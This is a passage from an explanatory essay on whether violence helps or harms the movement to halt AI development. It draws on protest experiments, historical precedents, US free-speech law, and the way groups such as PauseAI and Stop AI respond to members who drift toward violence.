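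Experiments can better isolate the effect of tactics. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments in which people learned about activists who used either moderate methods or extreme ones, such as blocking a motorway or vandalising property. Extreme methods reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its cause in five.

Extreme activists might still help moderate ones by making them look reasonable. Researchers use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that extreme activists do to moderates in the same movement. In two experiments with 2,772 people, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that learning about a faction with radical tactics made people more supportive of a moderate faction in the same movement. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted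 the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. A UN climate summit was taking place at the same time, so the protests may not have caused all of the increase.

Journals may be less likely to publish an experiment in which tactics made no difference, so the published effects are probably somewhat too large. Feinberg and his colleagues registered three of their experiments in advance, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result. The experiments also measure what people say right after reading a short description, which few of them would remember at an election.

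### Whether these results apply to AI

A radical flank can help only if people can tell it apart from the moderates. After the attack on Altman's home, reporters asked about PauseAI and Stop AI together, although the two groups have different rules. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, but she spent much of the week answering questions about a man she had never worked with. The experiments also compared moderates with people who block roads or damage property, and moderates might gain much less from being compared with an alleged murderer.

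Research on revolutions applies even less directly, because revolutionaries want to defeat the police, while campaigners for a halt want the police to inspect data centres and arrest people who break the rules. Violence against AI companies would therefore antagonise the officials who would have to enforce the halt.

The nearest precedent is the killing of Brian Thompson, the head of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. In an Emerson College poll, 41% of Americans under 30 called it acceptable, compared with 17% of all voters. The day after the killing, another insurer, Anthem, dropped an unpopular plan to limit payments for anaesthesia. Some people credited the killing, but doctors and politicians were already attacking the plan. UnitedHealthcare had a new chief executive within two months and continued to sell insurance. Even if fear influenced Anthem's decision, dropping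 one unpopular plan is a much smaller concession than stopping frontier AI.

These studies don't rule out that violence could help a movement against AI, but they indicate that it usually fails and turns away the people who could pass a law. Violence would therefore be a very bad choice even for someone who thinks extinction is likely and ignores the wrong done to the victims, because it would make extinction more likely.

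### What a halt coalition would lose

If activists turned to violence or threats, AI company employees who want development to slow down would be among the first allies they lost. During the lockdown, OpenAI told its staff to take off their badges when leaving and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Employees who fear a movement are unlikely to join it, and some of them are the potential whistleblowers that a halt would rely on.

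Violence can also lead to laws that punish peaceful activists. In March 1993 a man shot and killed David Gunn, a doctor who performed abortions in Florida. Fourteen months later, Congress made it a federal crime to block the entrance to an abortion clinic, with up to six months in prison for a first peaceful offence. Congress was also responding to years of clinic blockades by anti-abortion activists, but the murder made the law much easier to pass. A similar law protecting AI companies would make a sit-in at OpenAI far riskier.

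Lawful groups may attract surveillance as well. *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (קאהאן, 2026) reports that American security agencies are worried about groups that oppose AI. This does not mean that anyone is spying on PauseAI. But in 2010 the US Justice Department's inspector general criticised the FBI for investigating some members of groups such as Greenpeace on weak grounds, and for classifying some nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism. An activist who suspects an informer may stop trusting new volunteers, and a legislator may not want to meet a group that the FBI is watching.

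The longest-lasting effect of violence could be the damage to the argument for a halt. Supporters of a halt ask governments for inspections, prison sentences and perhaps airstrikes, and say that this is acceptable because the force would follow published rules. An attack by a supporter makes it easy for opponents to say that the movement simply likes force. People have already misquoted Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes as a call for individuals to attack AI companies, and a real attack makes that misquotation more believable.

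### Do warnings of extinction incite violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, thinks the people who warn of extinction share the blame. In Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Weiss-Blatt argued that belief in imminent doom can make almost any action seem justified. Kirchner, for example, said in a 2024 podcast that a criminal record does not matter if everyone will soon be dead. Reichstadter wrote the same year that if people treated AGI developers with reasonable precaution, "many would have a bullet put through their head". Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that young, anxious followers can become radicalised "even without explicit calls for violence".

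Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, says it is easy to confuse people who want to destroy technology with people who want to regulate it. Lubrano thinks that ignoring their concerns can lead to violence. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints.

American law clearly protects the people giving the warnings. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if they intend to cause immediate lawless action and are likely to succeed. Predicting that AI will kill everyone clearly does not meet that test. Even Reichstadter's remark might be legal. In 1969 the Supreme Court sided with a young man who had said at a rally that if the army gave him a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson.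 The Court treated this as crude political exaggeration.

Legal speech can still contribute to violence. Moreno-Gama's document discussed "our impending extinction", so warnings about AI probably influenced what he wrote. It is much harder to say whether they made him violent. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, he might have become violent over something else, or he might have been the kind of vulnerable person that Weiss-Blatt worries about.

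The dispute depends heavily on whether the warnings are true. Suppose, as an invented example, that they cause two attacks but lower the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives on average, so staying silent would be a terrible mistake. Someone who thinks there is no danger would see two attacks and no benefit. The two sides can therefore agree about every fact of the Altman case and still disagree about whether to keep giving the warnings.

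Some of the warnings come from people who are not activists. Altman signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. After the attack, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

Campaigners can warn of the danger without accusing AI developers of wanting people dead, and they lose nothing by dropping such accusations. "This technology could kill everyone, so write to your senator" gives a frightened person something useful to do. Reichstadter's claim that people at OpenAI "want to see you dead" turns a dispute about risk into an accusation of attempted murder. It is also false, since the employees would die too.

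### How groups try to prevent violence

PauseAI US makes its volunteers promise in writing to stay peaceful and lawful, and it rejects any protest sign that someone could read as a threat, including signs with pictures of blood. These rules are useful mainly for making clear what the group will not tolerate. They are unlikely to stop a person who has already decided to hurt someone.

Groups can also exclude people. Elmore said of Kirchner and Reichstadter, "I kicked them out". Expelling them protected PauseAI's reputation, but once they had their own group, nobody could hold them to PauseAI's rules. Stop AI has since removed both of them. Exclusion can leave an angry person with fewer friends who might talk them out of violence, so a group that expels someone dangerous should tell somebody who can keep watch.

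Stop AI kept Kirchner away from its money, told the police about its fears, expelled him and contacted security staff at the big AI companies. The group did not know whether he was planning anything, but if it had waited for proof, a warning might have come too late. A false report can ruin an innocent person's life, so it helps to report exactly what someone said or did, without guessing at what they intend.

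Moreno-Gama's visit to Stop AI's forum was a harder case. According to the group, he introduced himself, asked "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", and stopped posting when he was told yes. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it also ended the group's contact with him. A moderator could have privately asked why he wanted to know. That might have achieved nothing, but friends and acquaintances often get the best warning of an attack. The US Secret Service studied 83 people who had attacked or tried to attack public figures. Fewer than a tenth had threatened the target directly, but many had hinted at their plans to other people.

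Supporting a desperate member can look like excusing them. In a public statement, Stop AI told Kirchner "We care about you" and said that, as far as it knew, he had not yet crossed a line he could not come back from. The statement ended with "We WILL win". One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called that ending inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety, and insisted that Kirchner had to leave AI work for good. The reader was right about the ending. But a group can permanently bar someone from its work and still help them find a doctor or a place to stay, and someone who believes there is no way back has less reason to stop.

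Lawful campaigning may prevent some violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said after the attack that nonviolent organising was all the more important because it would "give people something other than violence to do". Nobody has tested whether this works on people who are close to violence, but trying it would take little extra effort because PauseAI already needs thousands of volunteers to write to their representatives.
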